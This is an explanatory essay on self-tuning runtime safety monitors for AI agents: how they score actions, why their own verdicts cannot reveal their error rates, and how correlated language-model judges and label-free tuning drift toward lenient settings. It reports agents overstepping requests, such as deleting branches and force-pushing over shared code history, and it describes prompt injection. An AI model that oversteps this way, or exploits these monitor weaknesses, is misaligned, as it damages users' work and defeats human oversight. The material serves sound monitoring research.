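# Runtime safety monitors that tune their own thresholds from their own verdicts

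## The parts of a monitor that tunes itself

A runtime safety monitor is software that scores each action or message an AI system proposes while it runs, then approves or blocks it. Such monitors matter most for agents, language models that use tools to run commands, send email, move money and edit files, often irreversibly. People who check each action themselves tire of it. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a study, 1,053 paid testers stopped a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while the company's automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made that monitor the default for new sessions on its individual and team subscriptions.

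Engineers usually choose a monitor's settings before deployment and revise them by hand. A self-tuning monitor revises them automatically, using its own past decisions. The main problem with this design is that those decisions may not contain enough information to justify the revisions.

### One action through the monitor

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents overstepped, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern.

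Suppose a monitor scores this command on three criteria, each from 0 to 1: how hard the action is to reverse (0.9), how far it goes beyond the user's request (0.8) and how much private information it exposes (0.1). These numbers, and the ones that follow, are only illustrative. Each criterion has a weight, which fixes how much it counts. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the monitor multiplies and adds:

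0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.70

The sum is the risk score, and a higher score means the action is more likely to be unsafe. The monitor blocks any action that scores at or above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, the monitor blocks the deletion. The monitor logs this decision, called the verdict, along with the action and the scores. The threshold and the weights make up the monitor's configuration.

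In Anthropic's monitor, a language model reads the user's messages and the proposed command and decides whether to block, without computing an explicit sum of this kind. Some published systems do compute one. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that do scientific research. The monitor adds 0.4 if the underlying request is harmful, another 0.4 if the proposed tool call forms a dangerous sequence with earlier calls, and up to 0.2 if the call is unsafe on its own. It blocks the call if the total is above 0.5, allows it if the total is below 0.4, and in between steers the agent toward a safer alternative. A monitor with such a middle option has two thresholds, and an operator can tune either.

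A monitor can use far more than three criteria. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that checks an agent's output against 1,000 written criteria in under two seconds on one graphics processor. The verifier returns a separate result for each criterion and does not specify how to combine them. A designer who combined them in a weighted sum would have to set 1,000 weights.

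### The second loop

The monitor described so far has a fixed configuration. A self-tuning monitor adds a slower process that reads the log and rewrites the configuration. Engineers have long used this arrangement in adaptive control, the design of controllers that adjust themselves. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Adaptive Control*, draw it as a regular feedback loop, in which the controller acts on a machine, and a parameter adjustment loop, which changes the controller. They report that early work on adaptive flight control, from about 1950 to 1970, produced several schemes with no analysis behind them, and that there were disasters in flight tests.

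The monitor's inner loop judges single actions, and its outer loop adjusts the settings. A simple outer loop might add 0.05 to the threshold after every 200 actions if the monitor has blocked more than 10% of them. Raising the threshold makes the monitor more lenient. Three such increases take the threshold from 0.6 to 0.75, so the branch deletion, which still scores 0.70, now passes. Changing the weights can have the same effect. If irreversibility contributes to most blocks, the outer loop might shift half of irreversibility's weight to privacy, making the weights 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The same command then scores 0.54 and passes even at the original threshold. Both changes happen without anyone finding out whether the earlier blocks were mistakes.

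An autopilot's adjustment loop has sensors that measure how the aircraft responded, but a monitor's outer loop may have only a log of the monitor's own output.

Some monitors also have rules that tuning cannot change. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes an access-control system that rejects any tool call breaking an explicit constraint in the user's request, such as a named email recipient or a spending limit, whatever the agent's accumulated risk. Anthropic likewise has "hard denies" for sending code or secrets to outside destinations. Such rules limit the damage a bad configuration can do, but only for harms that somebody specified in advance.

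### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Judging whether a verdict is right requires the ground truth, which is whether the action was in fact unsafe, established independently of the monitor. There are four possible outcomes: the monitor can approve a safe action (a correct approval), block an unsafe one (a correct block), approve an unsafe one (a false approval), or block a safe one (a false block).

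In Anthropic's example of a false approval, a user says "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent force-pushes, overwriting the history of the shared code. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its monitor had correctly identified the dangerous operation but treated a loosely related remark by the user as consent to it.

The false approval rate is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor approves, and the false block rate is the share of safe cases that it blocks. Calculating either rate requires ground truth about which cases are safe. A log of verdicts doesn't show whether each verdict was right, so the log alone is only enough to calculate the block rate, which is the share of all cases that the monitor blocked.

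Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. Ray (2026) measured this in *What Can Be Enforced?*, using GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to score 176 harmful and 176 harmless agent tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark. Ray used labelled harmful tasks to set the threshold so that false approvals should stay under a chosen limit, then counted both kinds of error on the remaining tasks. A looser limit means a higher threshold.

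| Limit on false approvals | Unsafe cases approved | Safe cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 44% |
| 20% | 15% | 16% |
| 30% | 25% | 5% |

The right row depends on what the monitor is used for. A bank might accept the first row for money transfers, but a programmer would switch off a monitor that blocked 44% of harmless commands. Ray also shows that, for any fixed information about the cases, there is a frontier: the lowest false block rate that any decision rule can achieve at each false approval rate. Once a monitor is on that frontier, tuning can reduce one error rate only by raising the other, and reducing both requires better information.

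Deployed systems face the same trade-off. Anthropic's monitor has a fast first stage, which is told to err toward blocking, and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. According to Anthropic, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, false blocks fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases. At these rates, if 50 out of 10,000 actions were unsafe, the first stage alone would make about 846 false blocks and 3 false approvals. Both stages together would make about 40 false blocks and 8 or 9 false approvals, and about half of the actions they blocked would be harmless.

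Unlike a change of threshold, a poor choice of weights can simply make the monitor worse. Swaminathan and colleagues tested both kinds of change on one language model. With the default weights, raising SciTrace's blocking threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 cut the tool-call safety rate from 92.5% to 90.8% and raised the rated quality of the research from 3.72 to 3.76 on a five-point scale. Setting the weight for dangerous sequences to zero cut safety to 86.0% and raised quality only to 3.74, so changing the threshold lost less safety and gained slightly more quality. Small differences in these results deserve some caution. SciTrace's score can never fall between 0.6 and 0.8, so thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7 should block the same calls, yet Swaminathan and colleagues report safety rates 2 percentage points apart, probably because of variation between runs or rounding in the code. Setting the sequence weight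 to zero lowered safety by 6.5 points, about three times that difference.

### Why operators want the settings to move

A monitor's error rate depends on both the monitor and its traffic. Ray ran Llama-Guard-3-8B, a content-safety classifier from Meta that answers only "safe" or "unsafe", in the same setting on two sets of cases. On a curated set of 60 labelled tool calls, it flagged 85% of the violations and blocked 9% of the safe calls. On cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, it flagged 54% of the injected instructions and blocked 10% of the legitimate ones.

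False approvals rose from 15% to 46%, while false blocks hardly changed. An operator who relied on user complaints about wrongly blocked requests would have missed the increase. Ray's explanation is that a list of harmful kinds of content carries over only partly to the rules an agent can break. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the AgentDojo set contained only 35 injected instructions and the classifier saw them without the surrounding conversation.

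The false alarm rate can also change with what the monitor checks. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which compares monitors for agents with a body, such as robots, Llama Guard raised false alarms on 2.68% of safe tasks when it checked what the agent perceived and on 18.39% when it checked what the agent planned to do.

The share of cases that a monitor flags can vary widely between domains, even with a fixed cutoff. *RAIL Guard* (2026) applied one cutoff to the outputs of several language models, and 46.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's coding outputs failed it, compared with 0.5% of its customer service outputs. The coding outputs may have been that much worse, or the scoring method may score code too low. An operator should keep the cutoff in the first case and relax it in the second, but the percentages don't show which explanation is correct.

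Traffic also changes over time. In simulations of shifting traffic, *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) found that a frozen threshold for tool calls came to exceed its error budget, while recalibrated thresholds, one for each field of the call, stayed stable. A model upgrade can also change the scores even when the traffic stays the same, so a threshold of 0.6 may become stricter or more lenient. OpenAI tells developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and that policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time".

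For these reasons, an operator who never changes the configuration also takes a risk. Relabelling a fresh sample of cases every few weeks would remove much of that risk, but it takes money and expert time, and unsafe cases are so rare that a random sample may contain hardly any. The monitor already produces a verdict for every action, at no extra cost.

### What the outer loop reads

Self-tuning systems differ most in what they feed back to the outer loop. Some use only verdicts, and RATION contains a small example. It limits how many tool calls an agent may make and how many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) it may use on a task. When the agent reaches a limit, the monitor holds the next call, prompts the agent to reconsider and multiplies that limit by 1.5. A limit of 17,000 tokens becomes 25,500 after one intervention and 38,250 after two. The increase is the same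 whether the monitor has interrupted an attack or a legitimate task that happened to be long. Du and colleagues chose the rule to avoid repeated interruptions at the same level of activity, and the increases last for only one task because the system draws up a new policy for each. On the hardest of their four benchmarks, RATION as a whole cut successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%. A useful monitor can therefore include a rule driven by verdicts, at least when the rule's effects expire quickly.

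Another kind adds statistics of the incoming cases, such as the spread of their risk scores or the mix of tools they call. An outer loop could keep the threshold at the score that only the top 1% of recent cases reach. These statistics can show that traffic has changed, but not whether it has become more dangerous. A monitor that always blocks the top 1% will still block only 1% during an attack.

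The remaining kind adds outside labels. An outside label is ground truth about one case, obtained from a person, an observed outcome or an independent test. *DreamGuard* (2026) uses only runs already known to be safe. It takes the highest risk score in each run, sorts those scores and sets a threshold near the top of the list. With 99 safe runs and a false-alert budget of 5%, the threshold for holding an action is the 95th score from the bottom. If future safe runs resemble the old ones, about 5% of them will trigger a hold. This method limits only false alerts, because safe runs contain no information about how many unsafe runs the monitor would miss. Ray's procedure on AgentHarm does the reverse, using labelled harmful cases to limit false approvals without limiting false blocks.

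This section focuses on tuning from verdicts alone, because it takes the fewest resources to run and has the least to correct it. Many real systems combine verdicts with other information. RATION sets its starting limits from the 95th percentile of past benign runs, then adjusts them based on its own interventions. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* proposes measuring the shift in traffic without labels and recalibrating when the shift grows large. Anulum's *Recursive Meta-Guard*, a product that already adjusts itself, optionally accepts ground truth for each decision. By default, its production policy freezes the thresholds when fewer than 20% of recent decisions have a label, so it can keep tuning with no outside check on up to 80% of them.

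## What a record of verdicts can and cannot show

Suppose a monitor has judged 1,000 actions, approving 900 and blocking 100. The table describes two worlds in which that could have happened.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions blocked | 80 | 20 |
| Safe actions blocked | 20 | 80 |
| Unsafe actions approved | 20 | 180 |
| Safe actions approved | 880 | 720 |
| Recall (share of unsafe actions that the monitor blocks) | 80% | 10% |
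| Precision (share of blocked actions that are unsafe) | 80% | 20% |
| Accuracy (share of all verdicts that are right) | 96% | 74% |

In world A the monitor works fairly well. In world B it does no better than blocking at random, because a fifth of the actions it blocks are unsafe and so are a fifth of the actions it approves. The log, including the risk score of every action, is the same in both worlds, so an outer loop that reads only the log will make the same change to the threshold.

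Many other worlds fit the log too. Anywhere from 0 to 100 of the blocked actions could be unsafe, and anywhere from 0 to 900 of the approved ones, which makes 91,001 combinations. They range from a monitor that is always right to one that is always wrong. A longer log doesn't narrow the range, because the same proportions are possible in a log of a million actions. Knowing how common unsafe actions are helps only a little. If an operator knew that exactly 100 of the 1,000 actions were unsafe, they could rule out world B, but recall could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

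Without further assumptions, a monitor's verdicts are not enough to determine its error rates, because different error rates can produce the same verdicts. Statisticians call such quantities non-identifiable.

Past labels alone don't solve the problem. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, considered an operator who has labelled cases from an earlier period and unlabelled cases from the present. They proved that even perfect knowledge of both doesn't determine a classifier's present accuracy, unless some assumption about what has changed fixes the probability of each label for each present case.

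Suppose the operator of the monitor in world A has checked all 1,000 cases, and the monitor later starts to block 200 actions in every 1,000. The old labels and the new log fit two explanations. Agents may now propose more actions of the kind that the monitor blocks, with a blocked action as likely to be unsafe as before, in which case the monitor makes about 18 false approvals per 1,000 actions. Or unsafe actions may have become more common, while the monitor still catches 80% of them and still blocks 2.2% of the safe ones, in which case it makes about 46.

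Garg and colleagues also offer a practical method for predicting accuracy, which uses old labels to find a confidence cutoff and then counts how many new cases clear it. On their image and text benchmarks, its predictions were two to four times more precise than those of earlier methods. They point out that it must still fail under some kinds of change. An example would be a new type of attack that the monitor confidently scores as safe.

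### What disagreement proves

A second monitor adds some information. If two monitors give opposite verdicts on an action, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 100 of 1,000 actions, they make at least 100 errors between them, so at least one makes 50 or more, and they cannot both exceed 95% accuracy. This holds whatever the actions were and however the monitors work. It doesn't show which monitor is worse, and both may be far below 95%, because they may also both be wrong on many of the 900 actions where they agree.

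*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes an alarm based on this kind of reasoning. The operator first sets a standard, for example that each monitor must be right on more than half of the unsafe cases and more than half of the safe ones. Nobody knows how many cases are unsafe, but it must be a whole number from zero to the total. For each possible number, the alarm checks whether any counts of right and wrong verdicts would match the monitors' tallies and meet the standard. If there are no such counts for any possible number of unsafe cases, at least one monitor fails the standard.

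All the conditions are linear equations and inequalities in whole numbers, so the check is an integer linear programme, a common type of problem that software can solve. If the program is correct, the alarm cannot be false, because it sounds only when the standard is not met under any possible answer key.

In their demonstration, three language models graded 281 arithmetic answers from a fourth, marking each one correct or incorrect. Mistral Large marked 27 answers incorrect, and GPT-4 Turbo marked 234. Suppose both models graded more than half of the correct answers and more than half of the incorrect answers accurately. Then at most 53 answers could be incorrect, because Mistral Large marked only 27 incorrect, and at most 93 could be correct, because GPT-4 Turbo marked only 47 correct. Those limits add up to 146, but there were 281 answers, so at least one model did not grade that accurately.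 The answer key shows that neither did. Mistral Large caught 26 of the 237 incorrect answers, and GPT-4 Turbo passed 21 of the 44 correct ones.

The alarm sounds only when two monitors' block rates differ by a large amount. If it uses only each monitor's total number of blocks, and the standard is accuracy above x on both safe and unsafe cases, the rates must differ by at least 1 − x, which is 50 percentage points for a standard of 50% and 10 points for a standard of 90%. The third grader, Claude Haiku, marked 146 answers incorrect. Comparing it with either of the other two would not have set off the alarm, although those two graders were both failing.

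Comparing two monitors' verdicts case by case is a stronger test than comparing their totals. If two monitors each block 100 of the same 1,000 actions but have no blocked actions in common, their totals match, yet they disagree on 200 actions, so they cannot both be more than 90% accurate.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) and *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extend the method to more than two labels. The demonstration uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a grader picks the better of two chatbot answers or declares a tie. One grader chose the first answer 5 times, the second 10 times and a tie 10 times, while the other chose them 4, 18 and 3 times. According to Corrada-Emmanuel, these tallies are enough to set off the alarm for any standard above 46%.

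That figure appears to be a mistake. Suppose the correct key favored the first answer in 6 cases, the second in 15, and neither in 4. One grader could have been right on 5, 10 and 4 of these, respectively, and the other on 4, 15 and 3. Both would have scored at least two-thirds on every label, so an alarm set at 50% should not have gone off. Human experts' votes show that both graders actually fell below 50% on at least one label, but the tallies alone don't prove it. The method's logic still holds, but its guarantee against false alarms applies only if the calculation is correct.

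### Why agreement proves nothing

If two monitors agree on every action, they may both be right every time or both be wrong every time. If the true label of a case they both judged correctly were different, both verdicts would be wrong, but the log would be the same. In the arithmetic demonstration, all three graders passed the same 33 answers, and 15 of those answers were wrong. A monitor that reads only its own log has even less evidence of its errors, because it can't compare its verdicts with another monitor's.

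Risk scores don't help here either. If two monitors both score a dangerous command 0.3 too low, the difference between their scores is the same as if neither had made an error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows more generally that scores and the spread between them cannot reveal an error common to all the judges without an external anchor or an extra assumption.

Asking each model about a statement and its opposite can catch some shared errors without labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses pairs such as one statement that 61 is less than 72 and another that it is greater. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if two models each accept both, they share an error whichever statement is true. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is a lower limit on how often the two models accept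 the same false claim.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, adjusting the models' cutoffs to offset a tendency to answer yes. On three of their datasets, between 8% and 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false, but contradictions alone were enough to prove only between 2% and 11% false. The other shared errors were consistent, with both models accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one, as they would if the false one were true. An operator could ask a monitor paired questions, such as "Is this action safe?" and "Is this action unsafe?", but a monitor trained to answer consistently would rarely contradict itself, however often it was wrong.

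### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Agreement does become informative if the monitors' errors are independent given the truth. This means that among unsafe cases, learning that one monitor missed a case doesn't change the odds that another missed it, and the same holds for false blocks among safe cases. Dawid and Skene used this assumption in 1979 to estimate the accuracy of doctors who reviewed medical charts, without knowing the correct diagnoses. Their method estimates the truth of each case from the votes, uses those estimates to calculate each doctor's error rates, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Spectral methods, which Parisi and colleagues introduced in 2014, calculate accuracies from the covariance matrix of the voters' verdicts.

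With three monitors there is a short formula, which Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2021) use in *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data*. It also requires errors to be symmetric, meaning that each monitor errs at the same rate on safe and unsafe cases. Count a block as +1 and an approval as −1. For monitors 1 and 2, let c12 be the average product of their two votes, which equals the share of cases on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Let a1 be twice monitor 1's accuracy minus 1, so a perfect monitor has a1 = 1 and a coin flip has a1 = 0. If errors are independent and symmetric, then c12 = a1 × a2, and likewise for the other pairs. Multiplying c12 by c13 and dividing by c23 cancels a2 and a3 and leaves a1 squared:

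a1 = √(c12 × c13 / c23)

Suppose that out of 1,000 actions, monitors 1 and 2 agree on 740, monitors 1 and 3 on 660, and monitors 2 and 3 on 620. Then c12 = 0.48, c13 = 0.32 and c23 = 0.24. The formula gives a1 = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, so monitor 1 is 90% accurate. The same calculation, which uses no labels, gives 80% for monitor 2 and 70% for monitor 3.

A square root can be positive or negative, however, so monitors with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree exactly as often as these three do. To tell the two answers apart, someone has to assume that the monitors are better than chance or check a few cases. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues show that the same two mirror-image answers remain in a fuller solution, which uses the frequency of each of the eight possible patterns of three votes and doesn't require symmetric errors.

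It is usually wrong to assume symmetry, meaning equal error rates on safe and unsafe actions, because safety monitors tend to miss a much larger share of unsafe actions than the share of safe actions they wrongly block. Suppose 5% of actions are unsafe, and three monitors with independent errors each miss half of the unsafe actions and block 1% of the safe ones. Each monitor is wrong on 3.5% of actions, but the short formula gives 2.2%. Even the correct overall error rate would not show that each monitor misses half of the unsafe actions.

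Dependence between monitors is a bigger problem. Suppose three monitors are each 80% accurate. Monitors 1 and 2 use the same base model and agree on 95% of cases, while monitor 3 makes its errors independently and agrees with each of them on 68%. The formula estimates accuracy at 97% for monitors 1 and 2 and 69% for monitor 3. An outer loop that set weights by these estimates would give more weight to each of the two near-copies than to the only independent check. The estimates don't reveal the error because all three are plausible accuracies.

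Running one monitor at three thresholds completely breaks the independence assumption. Suppose the strictest setting blocks 120 of the 1,000 actions, the middle one 100 and the most lenient 80. A stricter setting blocks every action that a more lenient one blocks, so neighbouring settings disagree on 20 actions and the outer two on 40. The formula then gives the middle setting an accuracy slightly above 100% and the other two 98%. It gives the same numbers in world A, where the middle setting is 96% accurate, and in world B, where it is 74% accurate. The middle setting always comes out above 100% if all three thresholds block different numbers of actions and the outer two disagree on fewer than half of the actions. In this case, at least, the error is detectable because the result is impossible. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues suggest using such results as a sign that the independence assumption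 has failed.

Taking a median can partly correct for dependence between monitors when there are many monitors and only a few dependent pairs. Chen and colleagues calculate each source's accuracy from many trios and take the median of the results. In a case study on labelling training data, this raised the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) from 64.8 to 68.1, compared with 71.8 when they used an equal amount of labelled data. The median works only if most of the trios contain no dependent pair, so it can't help when all the monitors tend to make the same mistakes.

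### How independent language models are

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey sampling, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), converts this to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the number above about 2.6.

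When all nine judges gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had been independent. The Dawid-Skene method did slightly worse than a majority vote, at 70.7% against 72.0%. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree on, and some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are now old. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

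More accurate models may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had each picked a wrong option at random. The more accurate the models were, the more often their errors matched, even after accounting for models from the same company.

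Choosing models from different companies helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgements from models' internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that when small models estimated rough quantities, 30 answers from one model were typically worth about 1.1 independent answers, and 30 from a mixture of models about 1.65.

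The direction of shared errors also matters for a safety monitor. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four language-model judges with clinicians on 50 medical answers. Measured against the stricter clinician, GPT-5.5 was too lenient 16 times and too strict once, and the other three judges also tended to be too lenient. If monitors share this bias, they will agree on false approvals, and the log will contain few disagreements to prompt a review.

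A low correlation between pairs doesn't rule out failures common to a whole group. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more models are all wrong at once. In the paper's test, 67 models all failed the same 17 mathematics problems. These were 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the share predicted by a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations, though the size of the gap is uncertain because 17 is a small number.

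Agreement still has some practical use. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), verdicts that failed an 80% consistency check had about eight times the odds of being wrong, so it makes sense to review those first. But 60% of the errors were among the verdicts that passed. It is also possible to use monitors whose errors are less correlated. *Exposure is not manifestation* (2026) compared a leading language model with a separate auditing tool on 720 replies. The correlation between their errors was only 0.10. Both were wrong on 27 replies, compared with about 18 expected if their errors had been independent. However, the auditing tool was much less accurate than the language model and got 27% of replies wrong.

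Researchers could measure these correlations because they had reference answers for the cases. An operator who wants to know whether two monitors fail together also needs reference answers. *JuryProbe* (2026) gets them by planting known factual errors, then counts how often the judges on a panel miss the same ones. Its estimate covers only the kinds of error it planted.

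## Choosing the best configuration and weights without ground truth

To retune itself, a monitor needs to rank the configurations it could switch to. It can't calculate from its log how accurate each one would have been on past cases, because the same verdicts fit many different error rates. Designers therefore use substitute measures that the monitor can compute from its log, but many of these can give a useless configuration the top score.

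### What the substitutes favor

Suppose a monitor with a threshold of 0.6 has judged 1,000 actions. Of these, 600 scored 0.1, 200 scored 0.3, 100 scored 0.5, 60 scored 0.7 and 40 scored 0.9, so the monitor blocked 100. It can apply other thresholds to the recorded scores without rerunning any actions.

| Threshold | Actions blocked | Agreement with past verdicts | Average distance of scores from threshold |
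|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 70% | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 90% | 0.25 |
| 0.6 (current) | 100 | 100% | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 94% | 0.56 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 90% | 0.75 |

The current threshold agrees perfectly with the past verdicts because it produced them. Any threshold that would change even one verdict scores lower, so an outer loop that maximizes agreement never changes the threshold, whether the current setting is good or bad. Agreement is still useful for limiting how many verdicts a single update can change.

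Choosing the configuration with the fewest blocks leads to a threshold of 1.0, which approves everything. Choosing the one with the fewest recorded incidents leads to the same threshold if the system records an incident only when the monitor blocks an action. Even if 100 of the approved actions were unsafe, the incident count would be zero. Choosing the one with the most "threats stopped" leads to a threshold of 0, which blocks the most actions.

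Maximizing average confidence always selects a threshold at one end of the permitted range. The measure sounds more reasonable because a score near the threshold is a close call. For a threshold t, it is the mean of |s − t| over all the scores s. This is a convex function of t (its graph never bends downward), so it is largest at an end of the range. Most actions here have low scores, so the selected threshold is again 1.0.

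Ruling out extreme thresholds doesn't help much. If the designer allows only thresholds from 0.4 to 0.8, both the fewest-blocks rule and the confidence rule pick 0.8, so the result depends almost entirely on the designer's limit rather than on the log.

Weights have similar problems. Suppose the designer looks for weights that divide the scores into two tight, widely separated groups. If one criterion can only be 0 or 1, such as whether a command contains the word "delete", giving it all the weight produces a perfect division, whether or not the commands in the upper group are dangerous.

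### Tests of label-free selection

Users of anomaly detectors face the same choice on a larger scale. A detector scores each data point by how unusual it is, and the user often has no labelled anomalies with which to tune it. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, ran the main controlled test of ways to choose a model without labels. They took 39 datasets with known outliers and trained 297 candidate models on each, combining 8 detection algorithms with many settings. They then used each of seven kinds of selection strategy to pick a model for every dataset without the labels, and graded the picks against the labels.

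Some of the strategies look at one model's scores at a time. Cluster-quality measures split the scores into a high group and a low group, and favor models whose groups are tight and far apart. One of them, the Xie-Beni index, is

XB = (sum of squared distances from each score to its group's mean) / (n × squared distance between the two means)

where n is the number of data points and a lower value is better. Ma and colleagues note that a model giving out zeros and ones at random would look good by this kind of measure. For the split, they even supplied the true number of outliers in each dataset, which an operator would rarely know. None of the ten cluster-quality measures did significantly better than picking one of the 297 models at random, and two did significantly worse.

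Other strategies compare the models with each other. Model centrality picks the model whose ranking of the data is most similar, on average, to the other models' rankings. The theory is that good models are close to the truth and therefore close to each other. HITS, an algorithm originally designed to rank web pages, repeats two updates until the values stop changing. A data point's standing rises when trusted models give it high scores, and trust in a model rises when it gives high scores to points with high standing.

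These agreement-based strategies beat random choice on average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model ranks true outliers above everything else. Random choice averaged 0.342, and the best version of model centrality averaged 0.404. But isolation forest, a fast and well-known detector, averaged 0.399 with randomly chosen settings, and no strategy was significantly better than that. Isolation forest was only about as good as the 84th-best of the 297 models on each dataset, so a strategy could have done much better. Ma and colleagues concluded that none of the strategies would be useful in practice.

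That conclusion needs some adjustment for a monitor. Ma and colleagues chose isolation forest as the baseline because it was the strongest family overall when measured against the labels, so an operator who follows their result is relying on ground truth from someone else's benchmark. They also objected to training 297 models only to do no better than with one. That objection matters less for a monitor, which can replay its log at a new threshold with very little computation.

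Selection by agreement also depends on the quality of the candidates. *TSB-AutoAD* (Liu, Lee and Paparrizos, 2025) compared 70 variants of automated methods on 308 time series, and model centrality finished near the bottom. None of its five versions beat a randomly chosen detector on more than 72 of the series. Liu and colleagues point out that poor detectors can also be close to each other. More than half of the 70 variants did not outperform random choice.

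One of the strongest methods in that comparison averaged the scores of every candidate instead of selecting one, and it beat a random choice on 268 of the 308 series. A monitor could likewise average several configurations, though this would not remove an error that they all shared. Liu and colleagues had also already tuned each candidate on labelled data, which gave the method an advantage.

### Where later methods get their labels

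Most of the methods that have done better since 2021 use labels from elsewhere. In *Fast Unsupervised Deep Outlier Model Selection with Hypernetworks*, Ding, Zhao and Akoglu (2023) trained a program on old datasets with known outliers to predict a detector's performance from its settings, its scores and the data. They tested it on 35 datasets, using 28 labelled ones at a time to choose settings for the other 7. On a scale from 0 for the best available setting to 1 for the worst, its choices averaged 0.30. Random choice and model centrality both averaged 0.56, and the default settings of a popular software library averaged 0.60.

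Borrowed labels work less well when the new data differ from the labelled data. The method did worse than random choice on three of five tasks with images of clothing after training on handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in time series. Two of the best selectors trained on labelled history fell from second and third place to 17th and 16th when the test came from a domain missing from their training data. A monitor tuned on another company's labelled incidents would face the same risk.

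Operators without labelled history can create artificial anomalies. *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection in Data Scarcity* (2026) describes adding artificial defects to product images and choosing the detector that finds them best. The paper measures regret, the amount by which the chosen detector falls short of the best one available. Using faint defects to choose a detector for each product category gave a regret of 0.016, compared with 0.029 for the best single detector across all categories, which the researchers had picked using real test data. Moderate or severe defects gave a regret of 0.024 to 0.025, so the hard cases were the most informative. An operator who plants test cases for a monitor should therefore probably include borderline ones, since almost any configuration will catch the obvious ones.

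Synthetic anomalies also have limits. In the same study, the detectors chosen this way were worse than the best fixed one at locating defects within an image. In *From Zero to Hero*, Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained models on one kind of artificial outlier and tested them on others. A model trained on one kind detected it almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.75 to 0.81 on the other four kinds. AUROC is the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

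OUTFORMER trains on a mixture of artificial outliers and then works on new data without tuning, so the user has no settings to choose. It achieved the best average rank on a standard benchmark, although its lead over some rivals was not statistically significant. It needs a reference set of only normal cases, and somebody has to confirm that they are normal.

Dai and Fan (2025), in *AUTOUAD*, came closer to doing without labels. One of their measures subtracts the median score from the average of the top 5% of scores and divides by the median, so it favors detectors that make a few cases stand out. They report that this doesn't always work, partly because a complex detector can overfit its training data. Their better measure compares a detector's scores on held-out training data with its scores on random noise, and favors a large difference. It consistently outperformed earlier label-free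 methods across 38 datasets. It still assumes that most of the training data are normal, and it could favor a monitor that easily distinguishes real commands from noise but misses an attack written to look like an ordinary command.

Published results can also depend on labels in ways that are easy to miss. In *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, Lu and Yan (2026) audited detectors that learn from normal graphs, such as molecules, and supposedly need no labelled anomalies. One widely used benchmark and 8 of the 14 other code bases they examined used the test labels to choose settings or to decide which saved version of a model to report. For the benchmark's 12 detectors, choosing the saved version this way raised the average AUROC by 5.12 points out of 100 compared with using the final version. An operator without labels can't make that choice and should expect lower performance than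 the published figures.

### One classifier as both filter and judge

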